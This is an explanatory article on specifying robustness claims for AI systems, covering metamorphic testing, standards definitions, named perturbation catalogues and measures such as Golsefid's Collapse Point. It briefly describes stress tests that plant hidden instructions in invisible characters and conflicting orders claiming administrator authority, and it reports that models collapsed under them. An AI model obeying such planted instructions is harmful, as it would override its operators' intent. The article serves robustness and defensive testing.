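# How to Define the Robustness of AI Systems under Named Transformations

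## What a claim of robustness has to state

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as it did when something about its input or surroundings changes. Engineers test for it because models often do well on a test set and then fail in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) mentions a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during its development, but could not grade many of the photographs taken in clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. That model clearly lacked robustness in some sense, but the word alone does little to specify which.

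In an invented example, a clinic uses an assistant, powered by a language model, to label patients' messages urgent or not urgent. One patient writes that a tightness in her chest began on 4 March 2026 and has been getting worse, and the assistant labels the message urgent. A tester changes only the date format, from "4 March 2026" to "2026-03-04", and runs the message again. The assistant now labels it not urgent.

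The supplier had told the clinic that the assistant was robust, and it could defend that claim in several ways. It could reply that its tests covered spelling mistakes but not dates, or requests for appointments but not reports of symptoms. It could reply that the clinic runs an older model under a different prompt. It could say it meant only that the overall share of correct labels holds steady, which one message cannot disprove, or that it had 99% of messages in mind and this one belongs to the other 1%. These replies are all fair, because "the system is robust" is compatible with each of them. No test result could count against a claim that leaves so much unstated.

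A supplier who claims that a system is robust has to state five things: the system and its settings, the inputs covered, the family of transformations, the property that should stay fixed, and the level, meaning how often the property must hold.

The system is more than the model. Its label depends on the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any code that parses the model's answer. Numerical precision can matter too. ISO/IEC (2025), the two international standards bodies, warn in a draft standard on neural networks that moving a network to different hardware can affect its robustness. To illustrate which inputs a claim covers, the draft uses a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Its intended inputs include speech with background noise, which is harder to recognise, but not Austrian German. Good results on noisy speech are no evidence of how well it recognises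 Austrian German.

A named transformation is a change specified exactly enough that another team could apply the same one. "Different date formats" is too vague, but "replace every date written like 4 March 2026 with the form 2026-03-04" is almost exact enough. The transformation family is the set of named transformations that the claim covers. The invariant property is what must stay the same under those transformations. In the clinic's case, it is the label, and the wording of any explanation the assistant also writes may change.

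### The general form

Let *f* be the system with its settings fixed. Let *x* be an original case, an input as it stands in the test set, and let *T* be one transformation. Then *T*(*x*) is the transformed case, the same input after that one change, and the system produces two outputs, *f*(*x*) and *f*(*T*(*x*)). Write *R* for the relation that these outputs must satisfy, *D* for the set of inputs covered and *G* for the transformation family. The claim is then:

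> For every *x* in *D* and every *T* in *G*, the relation *R*( *f*(*x*), *f*(*T*(*x*)) ) holds.

For the clinic, *R* is "the two labels are the same", but *R* can also require the output to change. Suppose the assistant also reports how many days the symptoms have lasted, and *T* moves the starting date back by one day. Then *R* is "the second number is one greater than the first", and an unchanged number would be a failure.

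A claim that *R* holds "for every" pair is strict, since a single flipped label refutes it. Most practical claims would set a lower level, requiring only that *R* hold in at least a share *q* of the pairs. An overall share can hide failures concentrated in one transformation. Suppose 1,000 messages are each rewritten in six date formats, and 60 labels flip among the 6,000 pairs. The assistant passes at *q* = 99%. But if all 60 flips come from one format, the share for that format is 94%. A clinic whose booking software writes dates that way would get a less robust assistant than the overall figure suggests.

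When *f* is a language model, it can give different outputs for the same input. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that this may happen even when the model always picks its most probable next word, because of details of software and hardware. A tester who ran the original message only once therefore does not know whether the date caused the flip.

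### Testing without an answer key

So far, no one has needed to know whether the patient's message really is urgent. That is useful, because finding out takes a lot of work. A clinician would have to read the message, a second clinician might disagree, and there may be ten thousand more messages. Software testers call whatever decides whether an output is correct a "test oracle", and they call the common situation in which no practical oracle exists "the oracle problem". Zheng and colleagues regard the problem as particularly severe for language models, because a summary or a conversation has many acceptable versions.

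Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way to find bugs without knowing the correct outputs in a 1998 technical report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). A test that a program appears to pass may still have missed an error, so they used its input and output to construct the next test. For example, few people know offhand whether 0.9636 is the right value for the sine of 1.3, but anyone can look up that the sine of *x* equals the sine of π − *x*. If a program returns clearly different values for the two, it has a bug, even if the tester knows neither correct value. A relation of this kind, which the outputs for related inputs must satisfy if the program is correct, is called a metamorphic relation. The relation *R* in the general form is a metamorphic relation.

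Zheng and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps. The tester picks source inputs (the original cases), builds follow-up inputs from them (the transformed cases), runs the system on all of them, and checks whether the relation holds. Their formal definition is slightly broader than the form above because it allows any number of inputs and lets the relation depend on the inputs as well as the outputs. The two-output form is enough for a single edit to a single message.

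If the correct label is the same for both versions of a message, a violation (the assistant giving them different labels) proves that at least one of its labels is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing which one. Matching labels don't prove that the assistant is right, because both can be wrong.

Whether a change to the input should leave the output the same depends on which outputs the system can give. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with film reviews. If "The movie is good" is changed to "The movie is excellent", a system that sorts reviews into positive, neutral and negative should give the same label. But if the system gave one to five stars, "excellent" would plausibly deserve an extra star, and a tester who expected the same rating would report a fault where there was none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu already acknowledged that their method generally needs knowledge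 of the problem domain, and language models have not removed that need.

Accuracy is the share of cases that the system answers correctly. Original accuracy is measured on the original cases, and transformed accuracy on the transformed ones. Answer consistency is the share of pairs in which the system gives equivalent answers to both versions, whether right or wrong. Unlike accuracy, consistency can be measured without an answer key, which makes it much easier to measure but also weaker evidence that a system performs well.

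### Why the word means so many things

Freiesleben and Grote observe that "robustness" is missing from the indexes of three of the field's most influential textbooks, and that each survey paper tends to cover one kind of robustness. They consider three explanations for this fragmentation.

People may disagree about what "robustness" means because they want it for different purposes. A maker of self-driving cars worries about adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool the model. An epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus can ignore those, but has to worry that people will change their behaviour in response to the forecast and make it inaccurate. It may also be that "robustness" is an umbrella term for phenomena with no common structure, or that the concept is redundant because a better-defined idea, such as generalisation, already describes the same thing.

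Freiesleben and Grote accept the explanation from purposes and reject the other two. Against the redundancy explanation, they argue that generalisation usually means performing well on new data from the same source as the training data, whereas robustness concerns what happens when the source changes. They still think robustness presupposes generalisation, because stability matters little in a model that performs badly to begin with. They answer the umbrella-term explanation by showing the structure that different kinds of robustness share.

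It has four parts. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable, and the *modifier* is the thing that changes. The *domain* is the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers. The *tolerance* is how far the target may move. In symbols, with *Y* for the target, *M* for the modifier, *D*<sub>M</sub> for the domain and α for the tolerance, the target is robust if:

> For every *m* in *D*<sub>M</sub>, *d*( *Y*, *Y* | do(*M* = *m*) ) ≤ α.

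Here *d* measures the distance between two states of the target. The "do" comes from the study of causation and means that somebody sets the modifier to *m* instead of waiting for it to take that value. A tester who retypes a date is setting the modifier in this way, so the causal vocabulary is harmless and adds little for tests on edited inputs.

The scheme fits the clinic except for the tolerance. The modifier is the date format, the domain is the list of formats and the target is the label. The distance between two labels is either 0 or 1, so a tolerance below 1 allows no label to change and a tolerance of 1 allows any label to change. Claims about individual answers therefore need the share *q* from the general form. Tolerance works properly when the target is performance, for instance "accuracy falls by no more than two percentage points". Freiesleben and Grote allow both individual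 predictions and overall performance as targets. The choice matters because, among 1,000 messages, 100 labels could go from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right without changing accuracy.

A full claim of robustness has to state both the range of changes and the region of possible inputs it covers. The word "domain" can mean either one. Freiesleben and Grote use it for the range of changes, while the 2025 ISO/IEC draft uses it for the region of possible inputs.

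### What the official definitions leave open

An ISO/IEC technical report on neural networks (2021) defines an AI system as robust if it can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". No system meets this definition if it is taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote cite theorems showing that every model's performance drops under some conditions, and a note to the definition extends "circumstances" to hardware failure.

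The definition also leaves "performance" open. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, compare a video filter for children with a detector of shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, so that hardly anything it lets through is harmful, even if it blocks many acceptable videos. The detector may need high recall, so that it catches most thieves, even if it also raises false alarms. If a change in the videos left the filter's precision intact but halved its recall, the definition would not determine whether the filter had maintained its performance. However, the workflow in the same ISO/IEC report begins with a statement of robustness goals, targets and metrics, so ISO/IEC evidently does not expect anyone to test against the definition alone.

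SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, records an older definition, published by ISO/IEC/IEEE in 2010: the degree to which a system can function correctly given invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This definition concerns correctness rather than maintaining a level of performance. It would also hardly cover the clinic's failure, since "2026-03-04" is a valid date.

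Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI by level of risk, does not define robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to do the same for robustness. Nolte and colleagues add that it does not explain what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness, or what performing "consistently" means. They interpret robustness as concerning unintended causes and cybersecurity as concerning deliberate ones, so the same edit to a date could fall under either, depending on who made it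 and why.

| Part of the claim | ISO/IEC, 2021 definition | AI Act, Article 15 | ISO/IEC, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and settings | "an AI system" | the whole high-risk system; no settings | neural networks, with new checks after changes of hardware or arithmetic |
| Inputs covered | open | open | provider documents the intended domain |
| Transformation family | "any circumstances" | errors, faults, inconsistencies | provider specifies the perturbations and their intensity |
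| Invariant property | performance, without a metric | open | provider specifies expected behaviour where the method needs it |
| Level | open | "appropriate" | provider sets a threshold before the assessment |

The openness of Article 15 is partly deliberate. The Act covers every sector, and lawmakers left the technical detail to standards. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can supply enough detail and want additional standards for particular fields. The 2025 draft supplies more than they feared, at least on paper. It repeats the "any circumstances" definition but adds a narrower term, stability, for invariant output under specified perturbations, which is almost the general form above. The draft may still change.

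The European standard is further off. The Commission asked for standards under the Act by 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. The website of DIN, the German standards institute, lists 4 August 2026 as the starting date for the project on the robustness part of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to the *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other.

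## Specifying the family of transformations

Two programmers could interpret the instruction to replace every date written like "4 March 2026" with the form "2026-03-04" differently. One might also convert "4 Mar 2026", or "March 4th" with no year. A patient might write "between 4 and 6 March 2026", which contains two dates but only one that fits the pattern. The assistant's own prompt may include today's date, and the programmers would have to decide whether to convert that too. Each choice produces different transformed cases, so two honest teams could get different results for the same assistant.

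A specification that another team could follow must define six things. The invented example below uses typing errors because, unlike dates, they involve chance.

| Part | Example: typing errors in patients' messages |
|---|---|
| Operation | replace one letter of a word with a neighbouring letter on a British keyboard |
| Inputs | English messages of ten words or more; the message only, never the prompt; no numbers or drug names |
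| Parameters and strength | 10% of the eligible words, rounded up |
| Random seed | 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Composition | one other change allowed, the date format, which comes first |
| Drawing | all five seeds for every message |

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. The same program with the same seed picks the same words and the same wrong letters every time.

### Why "noise" and "paraphrase" are not specifications

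A supplier's claim that its model is robust to typos could refer to very different tests. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) put typing errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in exam questions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gave every word a 50% chance of a typo by default, with a second 50% setting for the characters, and kept typos out of equations. In a twenty-word question, *LANTERN*'s mildest setting would put typos in two words, while *Brittlebench*'s default would put them in about ten. A model could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

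The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Kodavali and Singh treated missing letters and doubled letters as separate transformations from typos. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, typos lowered the accuracy of the worst-affected model by 10.6%, and missing letters lowered it by 8.85%. They also edited the answer options, in one version replacing the correct option with "None of these", which then became the correct choice. Detecting that the right answer is absent is a different task from identifying it, so results from this edit should not be averaged with results from misspelt questions.

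"Paraphrase" covers an even wider range. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, applied 32 kinds of rewording to maths problems and exam questions and measured how often each kind turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. The rate was 11.7% for extra whitespace, 27.9% for retelling the problem as a story, and 48.9% for splitting it into a series of smaller questions. These figures pool eight fairly small models. Only language models checked that the correct answer had survived the rewording, so faulty rewrites may account for some of the errors, though it would take a lot of faulty rewrites to explain a fourfold difference.

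The eight models also largely agreed on which rewordings did the most harm (the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.77). Because "paraphrase" is vague, a supplier could test only the kinds of rewording that did the least harm to other models and report good results, without knowing much about its own model.

The specification also needs to state where the operation applies. In Thakur and colleagues' scheme, a unit conversion runs only on problems that contain a unit, and a change of name has to replace every mention of the name, since a later sentence may refer back to it. Their catalogue includes a change of date format that they never ran. They also never ran ten other conversions of times, fractions and units, because their three benchmarks rarely contain them. A list of transformations is therefore poor evidence of what researchers tested unless it includes the number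 of cases each transformation was applied to.

### A catalogue of named transformations

When every team writes its own code for "typos", the results are hard to compare. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool from IBM meant to end this duplication. The tool offers 68 perturbations (Tran's word for transformations) in 11 families. A tester sends it a text, the name of a perturbation, its parameters and a seed, and gets the changed text back. The tool does not run the model under test or score its answers.

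| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| control | nothing | the text comes back as it was |
| word_level | words | British spelling in place of American |
| character | letters and symbols | capitals throughout |
| formatting | layout | line breaks at a fixed width |
| schema | JSON Schema, which prescribes the structure of a model's output | the same properties in another order |
| normalization | conventions of writing | curly quotation marks in place of straight ones |
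| padding | the beginning and end of the text | added blank lines |
| context | what comes before the text | a phrase expressing urgency |
| paraphrasing | wording and sentence structure | translation into another language and back |
| reasoning | how the task is put | a double negative |
| adversarial | hidden content | instructions in invisible characters |

Most of the perturbations are deterministic, meaning that the text, name, parameters and seed determine the output. The tool resets its random-number generator before each call and uses seed 0 unless the tester chooses another. Tran ran every deterministic perturbation 20 times across five seeds, and identical calls always gave identical output.

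However, if every team leaves the seed at its default of 0, they will all test the same set of misspellings, and their results will agree without showing whether that set was typical. Teams can check this by running several seeds. Kodavali and Singh generated their data with three seeds and report average standard deviations of 0.47 to 1.01 on MMLU, presumably in percentage points. That variation is small compared with a fall of 10.6%, but large enough to matter when two models are a point apart.

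Language models write the other perturbations, including all the paraphrases. (Tran counts 63 deterministic and 16 model-written perturbations. The total exceeds 68 apparently because it includes ten borrowed from Romanou and colleagues and one that IBM withheld over a licence.) Tran doesn't promise that the model-written perturbations are reproducible, since the same request can return a different paraphrase later. The name and parameters of a model-written family therefore describe only how someone obtained the texts. To let another team run the same test, the tester has to publish the texts, as Thakur and colleagues did.

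The catalogue also marks whether each entry is in scope, meaning that it is a natural change a real user could produce and that it keeps the meaning. Eight of the 68 are out of scope, including the ones that add hidden instructions, but testers can still use these to check a system's defences. Tran treats two perturbations as in scope that few patients seem likely to produce by accident: one swaps Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and the other makes the text appear backwards in many programs. The tool has no fixed selection, so the clinic would have to choose its own, preferably after looking at the messages it receives.

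The tester would also have to read the definitions. The catalogue's `date_unit` entry reformats dates that are already in the form 2026-03-04, the reverse of the edit that changed the assistant's label. It also spells out units after numbers, so having a name makes a transformation repeatable but doesn't guarantee that it makes only one edit. If a message contained both a date in that form and "5 mg", and the label flipped, the tester could not tell which change was responsible.

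### Strength

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) distinguishes the severity a tester requests from the severity the changed text actually has, because the two can differ for some transformations. A program can misspell exactly 30% of the words in a question, but a language model asked for a paraphrase that is exactly 30% different won't reliably produce one.

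Golsefid took 100 grade-school maths problems and had a language model generate changed versions in seven families, each with five levels of severity. Automatic checks, many of them made by language models, admitted 4,473 of the 5,673 candidates, and four models answered all of these. In five of the families the level depends on this score:

> score = 1 − 2*M* / *T*

*M* is the number of matching characters that the original and the changed text have in the same order, and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. An unchanged text scores 0, and a text with no matching characters scores 1. Each family has its own bands of scores for levels 1 to 5. If Golsefid requested a level 3 paraphrase and the result scored in the level 2 band, it counted as level 2. Otherwise a model might appear to withstand heavy rewording when the generator had not reworded the text heavily.

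The remaining two families have no such scale. Conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion at level 1 to an order presented as having an administrator's authority at level 5. The "knowledge boundary" family turns the problems into questions with no answer, and the right response is to refuse or to point out what is wrong. Its five levels are different kinds of unanswerable question, from missing information to an impossible premise, and Golsefid does not claim that they form a dose.

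To find where a model fails, Golsefid defines the Collapse Point as the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the unchanged problems:

> CP = min { *k* : acc(*L*<sub>k</sub>) < 0.8 × acc(*L*<sub>0</sub>) }

The strongest model, o4-mini, answered 98.0% of the unchanged problems correctly, so it counts as collapsed when its accuracy falls below 78.4%. The weakest, phi4-mini, answered 72.3% correctly, so its cutoff is 57.8%. An absolute cutoff of, for example, 75% would have counted phi4-mini as collapsed even on the unchanged problems. The drawback of a relative cutoff is that phi4-mini can get 40% of its answers wrong at some level and still not count as collapsed.

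Golsefid also reports Stability, which is accuracy with each test weighted by its score. Suppose a model solves a lightly changed problem (score 0.1) and fails a heavily changed one (score 0.4). Its accuracy is 50%, but its Stability is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. Stability measures correctness rather than consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to every version of a maths problem would have a Stability of zero.

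In the table, each cell gives the Collapse Point and then the Stability. The first row gives accuracy on the unchanged problems.

| Family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | none; 0.965 | none; 0.917 | none; 0.867 | none; 0.685 |
| Misspelling and other noise | none; 0.989 | none; 0.935 | none; 0.853 | level 2; 0.472 |
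| Formatting | none; 0.985 | none; 0.946 | none; 0.812 | none; 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none; 0.966 | none; 0.947 | level 1; 0.683 | none; 0.729 |
| Longer context | none; 0.990 | none; 0.934 | level 3; 0.648 | none; 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5; 0.871 | level 5; 0.740 | level 2; 0.692 | level 4; 0.561 |
| Knowledge boundary | level 3; 0.695 | level 3; 0.662 | level 3; 0.709 | level 5; 0.768 |

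All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, but none did under paraphrase or formatting changes. Results for the other transformations varied by model. For example, phi4-mini failed under misspelling, while gpt-4o-mini handled misspelling but failed under added text. The models were all at least a year old when Golsefid published, so the particular numbers matter less than the differences between families of transformations.

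Those differences are a good reason not to pool the families. o4-mini never collapsed in any of the five families that only reword, misspell, reformat or lengthen the problem. But when all seven are pooled, its accuracy falls from 98% on unchanged problems to 65% at level 5, which can wrongly suggest that the model breaks under heavy changes to the text. Golsefid traces the fall mainly to the impossible premises, which appear at level 5 and which three of the four models recognised only 7% to 8% of the time.

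The exact levels are also easy to over-interpret. The family of irrelevant sentences has 605 tests, or about 120 per level, and gpt-4o-mini's Stability on that family (0.683) is close to its cutoff for accuracy (0.714), so slightly better luck at level 1 might have moved its Collapse Point. The levels may also contain different problems, because a problem whose heavy paraphrases all failed the checks would be missing from the upper levels.

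### Whether changed characters measure difficulty

Golsefid chose to count characters because anyone can repeat the count and get the same level. That repeatability is useful, and within one family, denser misspelling plausibly makes a problem harder to read. But the score has some odd properties as a general measure of difficulty.

If a tester leaves a problem of *n* characters intact and adds *a* characters of other text, the score is about *a* / (2*n* + *a*). Doubling a problem's length with irrelevant text therefore scores about 1/3. Moving the second half of a text in front of the first scores about 1/2, although every word is still there. Deleting "not" from a long question reverses its meaning but scores close to 0. Golsefid's checks are supposed to reject that deletion, so the score does not have to detect it, but a small harmless edit can also change a model's answer. In one example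 Tran chose to illustrate flipped answers, the question asked which option is not a form of precipitation. Changing "of" to "off", an edit that scores below 0.01, changed a model's answer from "wind" to "snow".

The evidence from larger samples is mixed on whether bigger edits do more harm. Thakur and colleagues found that they generally did, using change in length as a rough measure of an edit's size. Rewordings that kept the length about the same broke 19.6% of correct answers, those that shortened the problem broke 28.9%, and those that more than doubled it broke 34.7%. Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with growing numbers of spaces, blank lines or quotation marks. Even many spaces or blank lines had little effect, but quotation marks caused sharp drops, so edits that add the same number of characters can do very different amounts of harm.

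The score measures how much of the text changed. For each family, the tester has to find out separately how much harm a given amount of change does. The harm may not rise steadily with the score, as the spaces and blank lines show, so a supplier that tests only the strongest setting can't assume that the milder ones are safe.

### Combining changes

People who write dates in an unusual format also make typing errors, so a realistic family will often allow more than one change at a time. Tran's tool applies one perturbation per call. To combine two, a tester passes the output of the first call to the second. The order can change the result. Applied to "hello world", `title_case` gives "Hello World", and `word_merge` then gives "HelloWorld". Merging first gives "helloworld", which `title_case` turns into "Helloworld".

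Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on Qwen3-8B with questions from MMLU. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single perturbations did, and reversing the order could change the result substantially. The test covered only one small model and one benchmark, but it is enough to show that good results on single perturbations do not carry over to pairs. Testing every combination is laborious. Without repeats, 68 perturbations form 68 × 67 = 4,556 ordered pairs and about 300,000 chains of three.

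Chains can also change the question. Suppose a tester paraphrases the patient's message again and again, each time starting from the latest version:

- The tightness in my chest began on 4 March and has been getting worse.
- My chest has felt tight since early March, and it is worse now.
- My chest has felt tight for a while, and it is worse at the moment.
- My chest has felt tight on and off for a while, and today is one of the worse days.
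- My chest feels tight on some days.

The first message describes a recent symptom that is steadily worsening, and the last describes an occasional one. If the assistant labels the first urgent and the last not urgent, it may well be right both times. Someone who compared only neighbouring versions might still accept each change.

Unlike "identical in meaning", "close enough in meaning" is not transitive. If each paraphrase may shift the meaning by a small amount ε, then *k* successive paraphrases may shift it by up to *k*ε.

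Researchers have observed this kind of drift. *From 'May' to 'Is' (2026)* followed medical texts through up to five rounds of paraphrasing. As the rounds progressed, a growing share of the results expressed more certainty than the original, while the share expressing less certainty stayed roughly flat. *LLM as a Broken Telephone (2025)* instructed models to rephrase 30 news documents while preserving their full meaning, but the texts quickly moved away from the originals in both wording and meaning. Similarity to the originals fell fastest when three different models took part in the chain.

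Text does not always keep drifting, though. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models (2025)*, similarity to the original dropped at first and then held roughly steady for most models, with a slight tendency to alternate between two versions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models (2026)* describes some chains that kept drifting and others that fell into short cycles, while translations from English to French and back tended to settle early. A steady similarity score is only partly reassuring, because replacing "may" with "is" barely changes a sentence's wording but can matter a great deal to a patient.

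A family that includes paraphrases needs a limit on how many can be applied in a row, and whoever checks the result should compare the last version with the original. Some changes, such as converting a full date to another unambiguous format and back, don't need a limit because repeating them loses no information.

### Continuous families, discrete families and how to draw from them

If an image can be rotated more than once, the limit on rotation has to apply to the total angle. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested image classifiers on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. Two rotations of 20 degrees are each within that range, but together they rotate the image by 40 degrees, which is outside it. Six rotations of 30 degrees turn a 6 into a 9, which changes the correct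 label.

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question needs no limit on the number of steps. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and reordering them again produces one of the same 24. The family does need a limit on its inputs. The tester has to exclude any question with the option "Both A and B", or rewrite that option whenever A and B move.

The two families also differ in how completely they can be tested. A tester can run all 24 orders, but has to choose which rotations to run because there are infinitely many angles between 0 and 30 degrees. The tester also has to settle details that "rotate by up to 30 degrees" leaves open. One is how to fill the empty corners of a rotated image, which Engstrom and colleagues normally filled with black. Another is how to blend neighbouring pixels, since the rotated pixels no longer line up with the original grid.

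Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a transformation. They picked one at random, or picked several at random and kept the most harmful one. They also tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of each image. Finally, they started from one transformation and repeatedly adjusted the angle and shift in whichever direction increased the model's error.

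The grid reduced accuracy by far the most, from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). Random transformations reduced it much less, though still by up to 30%. The step-by-step search works well for finding tiny harmful changes to individual pixels, but it was unreliable here because the error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, and the search tends to get stuck on a minor peak.

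A model can still fail at an angle between two grid points. One check is to make the grid finer and see whether the result changes. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness (2019)* reports that, for a similar family, accuracy was only slightly lower on a grid of 7,500 transformations than on a coarser one. This supports using the coarser grid for those models and images, but doesn't rule out failures between its points.

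Discrete families can also be too large to list. Ten answer options have 3,628,800 orders, and nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence. The tester then has to take a sample and report its size and how it was chosen. A random sample suits a claim about how often answers change, while a claim that they never change calls for a search for the worst case.

Thakur and colleagues used software that gave each problem more of the kinds of rewording that suited its contents, rather than a random sample. Between 3 and 92 rewordings per problem passed their checks. Because a problem with more rewordings has more chances to produce a changed result, they repeated the count with smaller random selections. With the full set, 67.2% of problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right under at least one rewording. Ten rewordings per problem found 93% of those problems, five found 74%, and one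 found 30%. A team testing the same models with the same catalogue would therefore report that about a fifth of the problems were affected if it tried one rewording per problem, and two thirds if it tried them all.

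## Specifying the property that should stay fixed

A tester who has two versions of every message still needs a rule for comparing the system's two outputs. For many changes, that rule should allow the outputs to differ. If a patient adds that she fainted this morning, for example, the assistant's estimate of urgency may well need to change. Where the output should stay the same, the tester also has to define "the same", because a language model can give one answer in many different words.

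### Invariance, equivariance and directional relations

In the table, *f* is again the system, *x* the original case and *T*(*x*) the transformed case. The sign ~ means "counts as the same as", and ≁ means the opposite.

| Relation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | *f*(*T*(*x*)) ~ *f*(*x*) | The date format changes, and the label "urgent" stays. |
| Equivariance | *f*(*T*(*x*)) ~ *T*′(*f*(*x*)) | The symptoms start a day earlier, and the reported duration grows by one day. |
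| Directional, one way | *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≥ *f*(*x*) | The patient adds that she fainted, and the urgency score does not fall. |
| Directional, any change | *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≁ *f*(*x*) | The patient asks for the nearest pharmacy in Leeds instead of Bristol, and the answer changes. |

Under equivariance, when *T* changes the input, the output must change by a matching transformation, *T*′. In the example, *T*′ adds one to the number of days. If *T*′ leaves every output unchanged, equivariance becomes invariance.

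As with the film reviews, the right relation depends on the output as well as the edit. Rotating a photograph of a skin lesion by 10 degrees shouldn't change the name a system gives the lesion. But if a system outlines the lesion, the outline should rotate by 10 degrees too.

Directional relations are easier to satisfy. An urgency score that rises from 0.70 to 0.71 passes, though a doctor might consider that rise far too small. The tester also has to choose between "must not fall" (≥) and "must rise" (>). If the score is already at its maximum of 1, it can't rise, so the stricter rule wrongly reports a failure. The looser rule, however, passes an assistant that gives every message a score of 0.5. One solution is to use the looser rule and also report how often the score changed.

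Researchers were already testing language systems this way before chatbots became common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing particular language abilities. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its types of test. An invariance test changes the input without changing the correct label, so the prediction should stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the label should change in a certain way. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which use simple examples to target one behaviour and don't compare versions of an input. According to *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), CheckList took the idea of paired tests from metamorphic testing and exposed weaknesses in how commercial models handled negation.

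In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList also gave them software that generates test cases and a grid of abilities to prompt ideas, so the relations may account for only part of the improvement.

Also in 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets. To make one, the people who built a test set edit its cases slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes, and record the new correct answer. This takes more work than a directional test, but it can catch a system that changes its answer to a wrong one.

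### Reordering the options of a question

Suppose a multiple-choice question is "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", with the options A) Venus, B) Mercury, C) Mars and D) Earth. A tester reorders them to A) Mercury, B) Earth, C) Venus and D) Mars. The system should still choose Mercury, so the letter it gives should change from B to A.

If π is the reordering, the requirement for the letter is equivariance:

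> letter( π(*x*) ) = π( letter(*x*) )

Here π on the right-hand side turns an option's old letter into its new one. The requirement for the content is invariance:

> content( π(*x*) ) = content(*x*)

The two formulas describe the same behaviour. A tester can use either, but mustn't require the letter to be invariant. The table shows what happens to two imaginary systems.

| System | Original order | New order | Same letter? | Same content? |
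|---|---|---|---|---|
| always chooses Mercury | B, Mercury | A, Mercury | no | yes |
| always answers "A" | A, Venus | A, Mercury | yes | no |

Four options can be reordered in 23 ways, and any given option keeps its letter in five of them. Across all 23, the system that always chooses Mercury gives the same letter as before only 22% of the time, while the system that always answers "A" does so 100% of the time. A tester who compared letters would conclude that the useless system was the stable one. If the tester compared the content of the answers instead, the system that always chooses Mercury would score 100% and the one that always answers "A" would score 22%.

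This mistake is easy to make because test software often saves only the letter of the chosen option, which is what it grades. Unless the software also saves the order of the options, nobody can later tell which answer the letter stood for.

### When two answers count as the same

Mathematicians call a rule for sameness an equivalence relation if it meets three conditions. Everything counts as the same as itself. If *a* counts as the same as *b*, then *b* counts as the same as *a*. If *a* counts as the same as *b*, and *b* as the same as *c*, then *a* counts as the same as *c*.

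One way to build such a rule is to extract a feature *h* from each output and compare only that feature:

> *y* ~ *y*′ exactly when *h*(*y*) = *h*(*y*′)

To compare exact text, *h* returns the whole answer. To compare numbers, *h* returns the number without commas or trailing zeros. To compare correctness, *h* returns "right" or "wrong", which requires an answer key.

Suppose a question asks how much of a drug a patient takes per day if she takes one 500 mg tablet three times a day. The correct answer is 1.5 g. The table compares four possible pairs of answers. The number comparison ignores units, as a simple program might, and the last column converts them.

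| Original answer | Transformed answer | Exact text | Number | Meaning | Correctness | Within 0.1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 g | 1.50 g | differs | same | same | same | same |
| 1.5 g | 1,500 mg | differs | differs | same | same | same |
| 1.5 g | 1.45 g | differs | differs | differs | differs | same |
| 2 g | 15 g | differs | differs | differs | same | differs |

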